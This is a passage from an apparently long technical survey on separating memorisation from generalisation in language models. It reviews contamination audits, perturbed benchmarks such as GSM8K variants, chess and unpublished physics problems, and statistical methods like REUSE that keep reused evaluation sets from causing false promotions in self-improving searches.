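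The definition is harder to apply to large language models, which are trained on most of their text only about once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) gives this as one reason to adapt the definition. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) instead grouped grammar tests by how much related material small models had been exposed to in training. Accuracy rose first on the tests with more related material and later on the others. This resembles grokking, but it doesn't show that the models began by storing individual sentences.

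Networks can also generalise first and memorise later. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, built an artificial language with 60 words in six groups of ten. Each sentence has six words, one from each group, in one of two permitted orders. A model that gives all 60 words equal probability at every position needs 35.4 bits per sentence, while one that matches the grammar exactly needs 20.9. At first, the networks improved towards 20.9 bits on both training sentences and new ones. Later, the larger networks went below 20.9 on the training sentences and got worse on the new ones, which is a sign of memorisation.

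Complete memorisation can look small when measured in bits. The training set contained half of all the grammatical sentences, so a model that knew exactly which half would need 19.9 bits per training sentence, only one bit less than a model that knew only the grammar.

### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues estimated that language models similar in design to GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which is another word for a weight. To measure this, they had to remove everything a model could learn by generalising. If the training data are random, a model can't beat guessing except by storing them. When each random item $y_i$ has $V$ possible values, the total number of bits stored is

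$$\sum_i \big[\log_2 V + \log_2 p(y_i)\big]$$

where $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct value. As the dataset grows, this total rises until the model is full. By this estimate, a model with one million parameters can store about 3.6 million coin tosses. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters.

If the estimate also holds for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the model's capacity is about 2.7 gigabytes. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its 825-gigabyte training collection, or over 8 gigabytes of text. Both figures can be right, because ordinary text is partly predictable and a model needs to store duplicated passages only once. The amount of text a model reproduces therefore can't be compared directly with its capacity in bits.

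The figure of 3.6 bits isn't a constant for all networks:

- Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, in a form they can use in other tasks.
- Song and Ye applied the random-data method to their small arithmetic networks and got about 0.8 bits per parameter.

These results measure the total information that particular networks stored after particular kinds of training. A total can't show whether a model memorised a given test question.

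Morris and colleagues also report that models memorise until their capacity fills, and that memorisation then decreases as they begin to generalise. The 2025 abstract called this point the beginning of grokking, but the 2026 conference version doesn't. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott dispute the claim because their networks generalised from the start. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Morris and colleagues varied dataset size, while Wang and colleagues followed individual networks through training. Song and Ye's small networks do show that spare capacity doesn't force a network to memorise first.

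### Correcting for text that is likely anyway

A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder, even if that exact sentence was in its training data. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a correction for this in February 2026. It counts a continuation $s$ of a prefix $p$ as memorised only if

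$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The first condition requires the model to produce the continuation often enough to matter. The second requires the continuation to be much more likely after this prefix than in general. To estimate $P(s)$, they average the continuation's probability after 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. They set $n$ separately for each model, using text that is easy for language models to predict. The logarithm of the ratio is the compression formula with $P(s)$ in place of $q$.

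For the largest OPT and LLaMA models tested, 55–90% of the sequences that count as memorised under a verbatim test failed the second condition. Names of well-known people and places often failed it. About 40% of the sequences in one collection also failed it, even though each had appeared only once in the training data.

The new metric needs no retraining, but Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain models to check it against counterfactual scores. For each of 50 Wikipedia passages, they trained a separate small model without that passage. The correlation between the metric and the counterfactual scores was 0.71, which makes the metric a reasonable way to rank passages but not a replacement for the counterfactual test.

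The correction works for common phrases but not necessarily for answers that a model can work out. The number 391 is unlikely after a random prefix and very likely after "17 × 23 =", so the ratio is high even if the model did the multiplication. Choosing $n$ from predictable text may exclude some of these cases. The metric also requires a sample of the original training data, and Tiwari and colleagues haven't adapted it to models that are trained further after the initial stage.

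### Measurements on code models

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used another method that needs no retraining. In a study published in April 2026, they gave eight open code models tasks from 19 test collections, then reworded the instructions or renamed the variables by increasing amounts. If $x_k$ is the version at strength $k$, the sensitivity of a task is the largest drop in performance from one strength to the next:

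$$\text{sensitivity}(x) = \max_k \big[\text{Perf}(x_k) - \text{Perf}(x_{k+1})\big]$$

They assume that small changes disrupt a memorised answer more than a general skill.

| Models and tasks | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| StarCoder on APPS, a set of programming problems | About 0.8 |
| Program repair, apart from Defects4J | 0.5–0.8 |
| Writing tests for programs | 0.4–0.7 |
| Repairing bugs from Defects4J | 0.2–0.4 |
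| Summarising code | Below 0.3 |
| Finding security flaws from CVEFixes | Below 0.1 |

StarCoder's training data included APPS, which fits its high sensitivity score there. But the data also included CodeContest, another of the 19 collections, and only StarCoder's APPS score stood out. High sensitivity therefore doesn't reliably show which tests a model has trained on.

Many researchers had suspected that Defects4J and CVEFixes were in the models' training data, but Djiré and colleagues suggest that the low sensitivity scores may reflect real generalisation. They also point out that a model that has seen many copies of an item may tolerate small changes to it without having learned anything more general. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, since a model may fail on a reworded task because it lacks the knowledge to solve it. A model that does equally badly on every version has a sensitivity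 of zero, so the score means little without the model's accuracy.

### Why there is no clean line

Most answers use stored facts and general procedures together. To work out the number of days from 20 March to 10 April, a model has to know that March has 31 days and be able to add 11 and 10. The model would still answer correctly if one page about March were missing from the training data, but it would probably fail if every mention of March's length or every example of addition were missing. The result of the counterfactual test therefore depends on how much related material the tester removes.

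The definition of memorisation has the same problem, because it includes near copies and somebody has to decide what counts as near. Tiwari and colleagues trained models on up to 180 variants of a sentence, each sharing only a fifth of its tokens, and treated success that came from these variants as generalisation. Gan and colleagues describe research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together a text from partly overlapping passages. That research treats this as a form of memorisation. The same correct completion could therefore count as either generalisation or memorisation.

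Even with an agreed definition, the counterfactual test requires retraining. For the network with ten points in a square, this means training ten more small networks, each without one of the points. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues reduced the amount of retraining for language models by using the same 400 models to score every document, but each model had only about 112 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues consider training hundreds or thousands of large language models impractical. Someone who has only the finished model can't remove a question from its training data, so they have to look for evidence of memorisation by changing the questions.

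## Tests that try to separate general skill from remembered answers

Testers who can't retrain a large language model have four main ways to find out whether it answers from memory. They can look for the test questions in its training data, alter questions it may have seen, give it increasingly unfamiliar material, or use problems whose answers nobody has published.

### Looking for leaked questions

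A test is contaminated if its questions, or near copies of them, were in the model's training data. Companies rarely publish that data, so testers usually can't search it directly. Instead, they search the web for the questions, or hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in.

Reddy and Karmakar did both in an audit published in March 2026, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* They examined MMLU, a public multiple-choice test, using 513 questions, nine from each of its 57 subjects. The audit covered six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B.

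The web search used the first 150 characters of each question as the query and collected short extracts from the top five results. A question counted as contaminated if the extracts contained both more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer. 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The highest rate was 67%, in philosophy, but that is only six questions out of nine, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

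A match shows that a question was on the web, where a model could have trained on it. It doesn't show that any model did, or that it needed to in order to answer correctly. Finding no match is also weak evidence, because the search can miss translations, rewordings and pages outside the top five results.

Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination added 3.0 to 5.4 percentage points to the models' scores, depending on the field. They multiplied accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4, which for science and technology gives 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4, or 5.4 points. The formula would give a positive figure even if no model had memorised anything, so it doesn't measure the effect.

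Each model also did two exercises in restoring missing text. In the first, it was told which answer option was correct and had to fill in a wrong option that had been hidden. In the second, it had to fill in a long word removed from the question. A model triggered a flag on a question if it restored at least half of the hidden option's words or the exact missing word. On average, each model triggered a flag on 72.5% of the questions.

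This figure greatly overstates the evidence for memorisation. The audit compares the models with random guessing, which would find the missing word about 0.002% of the time. But anyone who knows some French history can complete "In 1789 a crowd stormed the ___, a prison in Paris" without having seen the sentence before, and if the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, the hidden one is probably 30. A fairer comparison would use similar questions written after the models' training, and the audit has none. The models also restored 14.2% of the hidden wrong options word for word, which is better evidence of memorisation because the exact wording of a wrong answer is usually harder to work out.

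DeepSeek-R1 never restored a hidden option or word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a sign that it had memorised the content of the questions without their wording. A scoring fault could also explain the result, because DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a long response will seldom match a hidden phrase exactly but will often contain half of the phrase's words. In the same audit, it scored only 29% on ordinary MMLU questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which also suggests that its answers were misread.

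In the last part of the audit, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions in two ways, once with different words and once with descriptions in place of the names of key people or things. The models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the first version and 54.5% on the second. The second drop is 7.0 points, but the audit's breakdown by subject gives an average of 11.5 points. The two averages should nearly agree because they cover the same answers.

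Models could do worse on rewritten questions because they relied on familiar wording or because the new versions are harder. When a question uses a description, the model first has to work out what it refers to. The drops also don't follow the web matches as closely as Reddy and Karmakar suggest. Science and technology had the most matches, but accuracy fell by only 5.1 points in mathematics and 8.3 in biology, compared with 19.8 in both law and ethics. The audit is good evidence that many MMLU questions are easy to find online, but weak evidence of how much this has raised scores.

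### Changing names, numbers and stories

Researchers have altered GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school word problems, more than almost any other test. If new numbers change a problem's answer from 96 to 108, a model that can do the calculation should get both versions right, while one that has only memorised the original answer should fail the new version.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that one earlier study found a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, and another found that reordering the facts cut it by more than 30%. The paper's own tests started from 100 GSM8K problems. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when distracting context was added, and the stronger models handled most rewording and changes of format.

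Those 100 problems come from GSM-Symbolic, the best-known study of this kind. It made 50 versions of each problem with new names and numbers, found that 25 models did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The 5,000 new versions provide less evidence than 5,000 unrelated problems would, because all 50 versions of a problem share the same structure and tend to be hard or easy together.

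The new versions also contained larger numbers, although the original study had said that the range didn't increase significantly. After allowing for this, Długosz and colleagues found that the change in performance was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One of these eight, phi-2, did equally well on old and new problems when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that its difficulty was with calculation. For two others, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data. All 20 models were older and had fewer than 30 billion weights.

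In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models, including GPT-5.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had language models write a new story around each problem while keeping its numbers and answer. For instance, a problem about bacteria infecting people might become one about a rumour spreading. They applied the same method to GSM-Symbolic and to GSM-Plus, whose changes to problems include irrelevant facts and different arithmetic. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from the original GSM8K problems. The GPT models used medium reasoning effort.

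| Alteration | Average of 14 model settings | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem in other words | −1.2 | −0.1 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| New story, same numbers | −4.0 | −2.6 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | −2.4 | −1.3 | −5.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM-Symbolic with a new story | −8.3 | −7.6 | −11.8 | −6.7 |
| Mixed alterations (GSM-Plus) | −5.4 | −3.8 | −6.5 | −4.2 |
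| GSM-Plus with a new story | −13.5 | −9.1 | −18.4 | −11.5 |

The larger drops come at least partly from harder problems. Singh and colleagues gave each new story to three other models and, if all three solved it, kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. This filter removes easy problems from the altered set but not from the original set. Suppose a model always solves 900 of 1,000 altered problems and solves the other 100 half the time, for a score of 95%. If the filter removes 600 of the 900, the score falls to 87.5%, though neither the model nor the remaining problems have changed. When Singh and colleagues removed every story that all three models solved, the average relative drop reached about 28%.

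Some rewrites also required extra calculation. In one version of a problem, a shopper has $11 left from $1,100, but in another the shopper has 1% left, so the model has to calculate the $11 first. Other rewrites mixed cents with dollars or described a quantity as twice an earlier one. Human reviewers checked that the problems were clear and coherent, but nobody measured whether people also found them harder.

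Rewording the GSM8K problems changes their difficulty least, and it lowered the average score by only about one point, so these models depended little on the exact wording. They could still have recognised a reworded problem and recalled its answer, so new numbers are a better test. The average drop on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers, was also small, at 2.4 points, and part of that may be because its numbers are larger.

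A model's wrong answer can help show whether it was recalling an answer or struggling with the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changes one number in a problem that the model has solved and checks whether it still gives the old answer. If 12 boxes of 8 pencils become 12 boxes of 9, an answer of 96 suggests memory, while an answer of 106 looks like an arithmetic error. Singh and colleagues found a similar sign when a few of their rewrites accidentally changed the required calculation and models sometimes still gave the original answer.

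They also found that new stories lowered scores by about 5% on a reasoning test from 2022, hardly at all on one from 2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. We would expect this pattern if models had memorised the older tests, but it could also arise because the three tests cover different skills.

Another way to avoid altering the difficulty is to write new questions of the same kind. *MatheMagic* (2025) describes GSM1K, a set of new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Scores were lower on GSM1K, but the comparison depends on how closely the two sets match.

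### Moving away from familiar material

Chess allows testers to vary familiarity in steps. Millions of games are on record, so testers can count how often a position has occurred, and the rules are the same in every position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave language models 500 positions of each of three types:

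- **Familiar:** opening positions that occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million master games.
- **Less familiar:** positions reached by ten random moves from each side and absent from the database.
- **Unfamiliar:** random arrangements of the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side, also absent from the database.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to suggest the best move. The chess engine Stockfish then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000, which was also the score for an illegal move. The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

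| Model | Familiar | Less familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (62.8%) | 893 (82.4%) | 989 (95.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14.4%) | 514 (28.0%) | 849 (67.6%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |

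The GPT figures are for moves written as start and end squares, and the others are for standard chess notation. Gemini and Claude used their lowest reasoning settings. Claude's last figure also understates its performance, because 200 of its 500 answers for unfamiliar positions hit a length limit. In the other 300, 54.3% of the moves were illegal.

Every model did worse as positions became less familiar, but the experiment only partly controlled for difficulty. Pleiss and colleagues divided each model's loss on legal moves by the loss from random legal moves, and the pattern remained. In unfamiliar positions, the GPT models without extra reasoning did no better than random even when they found a legal move. Dividing by the random loss accounts for how much damage a bad move does, but not for how hard a good one is to find. The average loss of Leela Chess Zero, a neural network built for chess,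 ranged from 4 in one type of position to 54 in another, so the three types were probably not equally hard.

Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves, since a player who knows the rules should be able to apply them in any position. But placing the pieces at random unintentionally left the side to move in check, with its king under attack, in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must deal with the attack, which rules out most moves. Depending on the model, 57–97% of the illegal moves in unfamiliar positions were made in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in about 22% of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check and 1% of the others.

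Familiarity still seems to matter for the weaker settings. Even when the researchers left out positions in check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in less familiar positions to 51.7% in unfamiliar ones. They didn't test people on the same positions, so the experiment can't show how much a human player's moves would have worsened.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly amplifies memorisation, because it reduced GPT-5's average loss by a larger percentage in familiar positions than in unfamiliar ones. The results for the middle group, less familiar positions, don't fit this conclusion well. Reasoning reduced the loss there by about 85%, the largest percentage of the three groups, and GPT-5 made no illegal moves in 500 positions that were missing from the database, so it couldn't have recalled a recorded master's reply to any of them. Its reasoning also grew longer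 as positions became stranger, from about 3,400 tokens for a familiar position to 17,000 for an unfamiliar one. The study gives good evidence that models without extended reasoning depend on familiar patterns, but much weaker evidence that models with it do.

### Problems without a published answer

If nobody has published the answer to a problem, a model can't have memorised it from public text. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 such problems from theoretical physicists. Some came from unpublished notes, but more often a contributor changed a calculation from a recent paper so that it had a new answer. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. The answers were numbers that a model couldn't easily guess.

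OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with software tools and web access, got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of about $2.30 per problem. Without web access it got 46. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 both with and without web access, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 27 with it and 25 without. Each result comes from a single run.

One problem built on a published paper about a certain kind of black hole in five dimensions, but required a related quantity in four. Solvers had to adapt the equations, which have no exact solution, and then write a program to solve them numerically. One of the paper's own authors needed about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 failed even with web access because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, as a solver relying on stored or copied material would.

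Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their answers, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers leaked to the companies that train the models. But several of GPT-6 Astra's answers differed from the experts' original answers, and when the experts checked, they found that the model's answers were correct and their own solutions had mistakes. If the model had memorised leaked answers to those questions, it would have repeated the mistakes.

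Memory still contributed a lot. Most models did almost as well without the web, even on problems that depended on formulas or notation from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models had memorised large parts of the physics literature. GPT-6 Astra therefore succeeded by combining memorised methods with calculations that nobody had published, which still counts as generalisation. If a self-improving search had proposed these 50 problems as new tasks for GPT-6 Astra, a novelty check would have rejected nearly all of them as already solvable.

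Open problems are a stronger test, because no person knows the answer when the model starts. An important one concerned logical formulas whose variables can be true or false. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the basic question as how long it takes to find out whether some choice of values makes a formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination of values for $n$ variables takes $2^n$ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero.

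Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. The method also counts all the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI announced a similar result from its own model on 26 October.

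Claude can't have recalled this algorithm from the literature, because the literature didn't contain one. Many published results assumed that no such algorithm existed, so a model repeating what it had read would have been more likely to defend that assumption. Claude also found the core of the algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement. The result has a computer-checked version in Lean, so a proof that only looked plausible wouldn't have been enough. The paper cites 92 earlier works, so Claude had many known techniques to build on, but it had to find the combination that worked.

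Neither result measures how broad the skill is. The fifty problems weren't a random sample from a defined source, because the organisers invited experts they knew and needed problems with answers that a program could check. Contributors also kept back their most important open problems, which they preferred to publish themselves. Even a random sample of fifty would have a Hoeffding margin of about 19 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's score therefore shows that the model can do many specialised calculations, but not how often it would succeed across physics as a whole.

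The 3-SAT result is a single success, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many other problems its models tried and failed to solve. The result could have come from a model that solves one in five open problems or from one that solves one in 500. Anthropic's account of work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, gives some idea of how many attempts can fail before one succeeds. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When a staff member asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound.

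Proving that a fast method exists is also a different task from solving large formulas quickly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The achievement is new mathematics, but it doesn't show that the model can solve large 3-SAT problems in practice.

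People also chose the starting question for both results. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that AI agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when they get stuck. When asked to invent problems, the agents tend to focus on details that physicists find uninteresting. A system that sets its own tasks would need to do both well.

An unpublished problem works as this kind of test only for a limited time. Chandra and colleagues have now put all 50 problems online, and the solution to one appeared in print after their experiments. A future model could score 50 out of 50 because it trained on the answers.

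## Choosing improvements with a test set that is used again and again

A test can lose its value even if nobody trains on its answers. Suppose a self-improving search scores every new version of its solver on the same 2,000 tasks and keeps the versions that score higher. The search's choices gradually fit those tasks, so the score can rise while performance on other tasks stays the same. This is called adaptive overfitting. It produces false promotions, which are accepted changes that don't improve performance on the underlying range of tasks.

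A search could avoid the problem by proving that each change is an improvement, without running any test.

### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as expected future reward. The proof searcher tries out pairs, each containing a rewrite and a possible proof, until it proves that

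$$\text{utility of switching to the new code now} > \text{utility of leaving the code as it is}$$

The program then runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side, the value of leaving the code as it is, already includes the value of any better rewrite the program might find later, because the search would continue. An accepted rewrite is therefore better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial proof searcher. PowerPlay takes the first acceptable change it finds, without comparing it with continuing the search.

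The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some useful changes can't be proved useful from the given axioms. Others have proofs that are too long to find. The initial searcher divides its time among programs that write proofs, favouring short programs as OOPS does. It is slower than the best such program by only a constant factor, but for a 60-bit program that factor is about $2^{60}$, or a billion billion.

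It is easy to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile if it takes a moment and doubles the speed of a routine that the machine will use for years. Most changes to a language model are harder to reason about. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty doesn't rule out a proof, but that a suitable model and a proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system. To prove that a new prompt will help a language model answer customers' questions, someone would need axioms about the customers and a manageable description of billions of weights. It is much easier to run the old and new prompts on 2,000 questions and compare the scores.

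### How the scores mislead

A search that picks the highest-scoring of several candidates tends to pick one whose score was raised by luck. Suppose it proposes eight candidates, all as good as the present solver. Each gets a different result from the present solver on 100 of the 2,000 tasks, and chance alone decides which of the two solves each of those 100. A given candidate then has a 46% chance of solving more tasks than the present solver. If the candidates' results are independent, there is an over 99% chance that at least one of the eight does so, and the best of them scores about 0.7 percentage points higher than the present solver on average.

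Each extra round of testing adds another chance of error. If a search tests one useless candidate per round, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it will accept about ten in 200 rounds. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a search that adjusted the settings of a numerical method. When the search kept every change that did better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of the runs accepted, within 40 rounds, at least one change that brought no real improvement.

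Both problems would occur even with new test tasks in every round. Reusing the same tasks adds another problem, because the search can design later candidates in response to earlier scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin tosses, so no solver can average more than 50% on new questions. A search submits 200 solvers that guess at random and keeps the roughly 100 that score above half. These average about 51.3% on the test. The search then combines them by majority vote into one solver, which scores about 60% on the test but still only 50% on new questions.

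The search gained ten points using only whether each of 200 solvers scored above or below half. It had no access to the questions' answers and did no training on them. Hoeffding's bound doesn't cover the combined solver, because it assumes that the solver was fixed before the test questions were drawn.

### Earlier ways to make a test last

Statisticians studied this problem before self-improving agents existed. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout, a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. When the analyst asks for a score, the program compares the scores on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added.

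In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the coin-toss example, nearly all of the 200 random solvers would get the same published score, so the search would get little information from the scores.

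In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues measured how much years of reuse had harmed ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as a test. They gathered new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11–14 percentage points, probably because the new photographs were somewhat harder and not because of overfitting. The models stayed in nearly the same order, and the ones that had improved most on the old test had also improved on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old photographs, the later models should have lost much of their lead.

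*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites this among several studies in which reusing a test set did less harm than worst-case theory allows. The theory has to cover searches like the one in the coin-toss example, whereas people usually submit designs that they have some other reason to believe in. These findings are less reassuring for an automated search, which can make more than a thousand comparisons in a single run and may have no reason for a change except an earlier score.

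### REUSE: counting the possible histories

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, lets a search use one fixed evaluation set for the whole run. Each round, the proposer suggests $K$ candidates. REUSE compares each with the current solver on the same tasks and reports only which candidate it accepted, if any. The proposer gets no scores or list of failed tasks, so it needs separate development data to learn from.

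The comparison uses only the tasks on which the two solvers get different results. If a candidate is no better than the present solver, it wins each of these tasks with probability at most one half. The p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number of wins if each of these tasks were decided by a fair coin toss. A small p-value is evidence that the candidate is better.

Decisions alone still reveal something about the evaluation set, as the coin-toss example shows, so returning only decisions isn't enough. REUSE accounts for this by covering every sequence of decisions the proposer could have received. Once the proposer's random choices and development data are fixed, each possible sequence determines the candidates, whatever tasks are in the evaluation set, so an ordinary test of those candidates is valid. The real run follows one of these sequences, so if the tests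 for all of them are correct at once, the real run's tests are correct too.

The number of sequences is manageable if the search accepts few changes. If it has accepted $p$ changes before round $t$, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}$ ways to choose the rounds and $K^p$ ways to choose the candidates. Before round 200, with three changes accepted from groups of eight, there are about 660 million possibilities. REUSE divides its total permitted probability of error, $\alpha$, among them, so that each comparison gets

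$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The factors $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ divide the allowed error probability among all rounds and all numbers of accepted changes, so the total never exceeds $\alpha$, however long the search runs. The extra factor of $K$ accounts for picking the best of $K$ candidates.

In the first round with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 8$, no change has been accepted yet, so each comparison gets $0.05/(2 \times 2 \times 8)$, or about 0.00156. REUSE uses half of this to decide whether to accept, so the threshold is about 0.00078. It uses the other half to estimate a minimum size for the improvement. Suppose a candidate and the present solver differ on 40 tasks, and the candidate wins 30 of them. The p-value is about 0.0011, so an ordinary test at 0.05 would accept the candidate, but REUSE rejects it. With 31 wins the p-value is about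 0.00034, and REUSE accepts.

The standard rises quickly. In round 10, after two accepted changes, the threshold is about one in a billion, so a candidate would have to win 38 of the 40 tasks. A larger evaluation set helps, because a real improvement then produces more wins. If the two solvers differ on 5% of tasks, an evaluation set of 2,000 tasks can reliably detect an improvement of about 1.9 percentage points in the first round and 3.2 in round 10. With 10,000 tasks, these figures fall to about 0.8 and 1.4.

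Sun and colleagues also prove that, for one broad class of acceptance rules, the required evidence has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of accepted changes. If it grows much more slowly, a proposer similar to the coin-toss search can defeat the rule. This proposer attaches a random, useless feature to each small but real improvement. Every acceptance is therefore correct, but the acceptances also show which useless features happen to do well on the evaluation set. The proposer then combines those features into a single candidate that scores well but improves nothing.

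### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies patches of forest by their type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program's method and settings. They ran each acceptance rule 30 times with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with one of 10,000. A separate set of 50,000 examples, which no rule could use, showed whether each accepted change was a real improvement. The table gives the results for the 2,000-example evaluation set.

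| Acceptance rule | Final improvement | Accepted changes | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest measured gain | 7.04 points | 390 | 75 (19.2%) |
| Largest measured gain, starting from one of the four top scorers | 6.72 points | 429 | 89 (20.7%) |
| Separate test of each candidate at 0.05 | 6.45 points | 193 | 4 (2.1%) |
| Error budget split evenly over 1,600 comparisons | 2.35 points | 38 | 0 |
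| REUSE | 7.02 points | 97 | 0 |

REUSE reached almost the same final performance as the rule that accepted the largest measured gain, but it made only a quarter as many changes and no false promotions. With 10,000 examples, both improved the program by 7.19 points, and REUSE again made no false promotions, while the other rule made 71.

The false promotions did little damage. Under the largest-gain rule, the worst one lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and later changes made up for such losses. The evaluation set of 2,000 overstated this rule's final improvement by only 0.43 points. This fits the earlier finding that reusing a test set often does less harm than it could.

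The experiment also doesn't show that counting histories prevented the false promotions. The even split of the error budget prevented them too, although it doesn't account for adaptive candidates. It accepted very few changes with 2,000 examples, but with 10,000 it came within 0.3 points of REUSE. The separate tests at 0.05 made only seven false promotions among 436 accepted changes across both sizes, compared with none among 274 for REUSE.

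REUSE had a further advantage over the other rules. Its proposer built up a draft on the development data until it looked clearly better there, and only then submitted it to the evaluation set. In ten later runs, REUSE used the evaluation set about four times per run on average. When Sun and colleagues tested a candidate on the evaluation set at every step, REUSE still made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it accepted one change per run instead of 3.2. Much of its lead over the even split may therefore come from drafting on the development data.

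The final test on the evaluation set still matters. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues weakened the development stage so that poor candidates could pass it. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no real improvement and accepted 47 that did. Without the final test, the search made six false promotions in ten runs.

The guarantee requires an evaluation set that had no influence on the initial solver. This is easy to arrange for a small classifier. For a language model trained on web text, a public benchmark may already be in the training data, and REUSE can't correct for that. The experiment also covers only one classification task with a limited set of changes, so it doesn't show how much progress an agent that rewrites its own code could make under REUSE.

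### Other ways to limit false promotions

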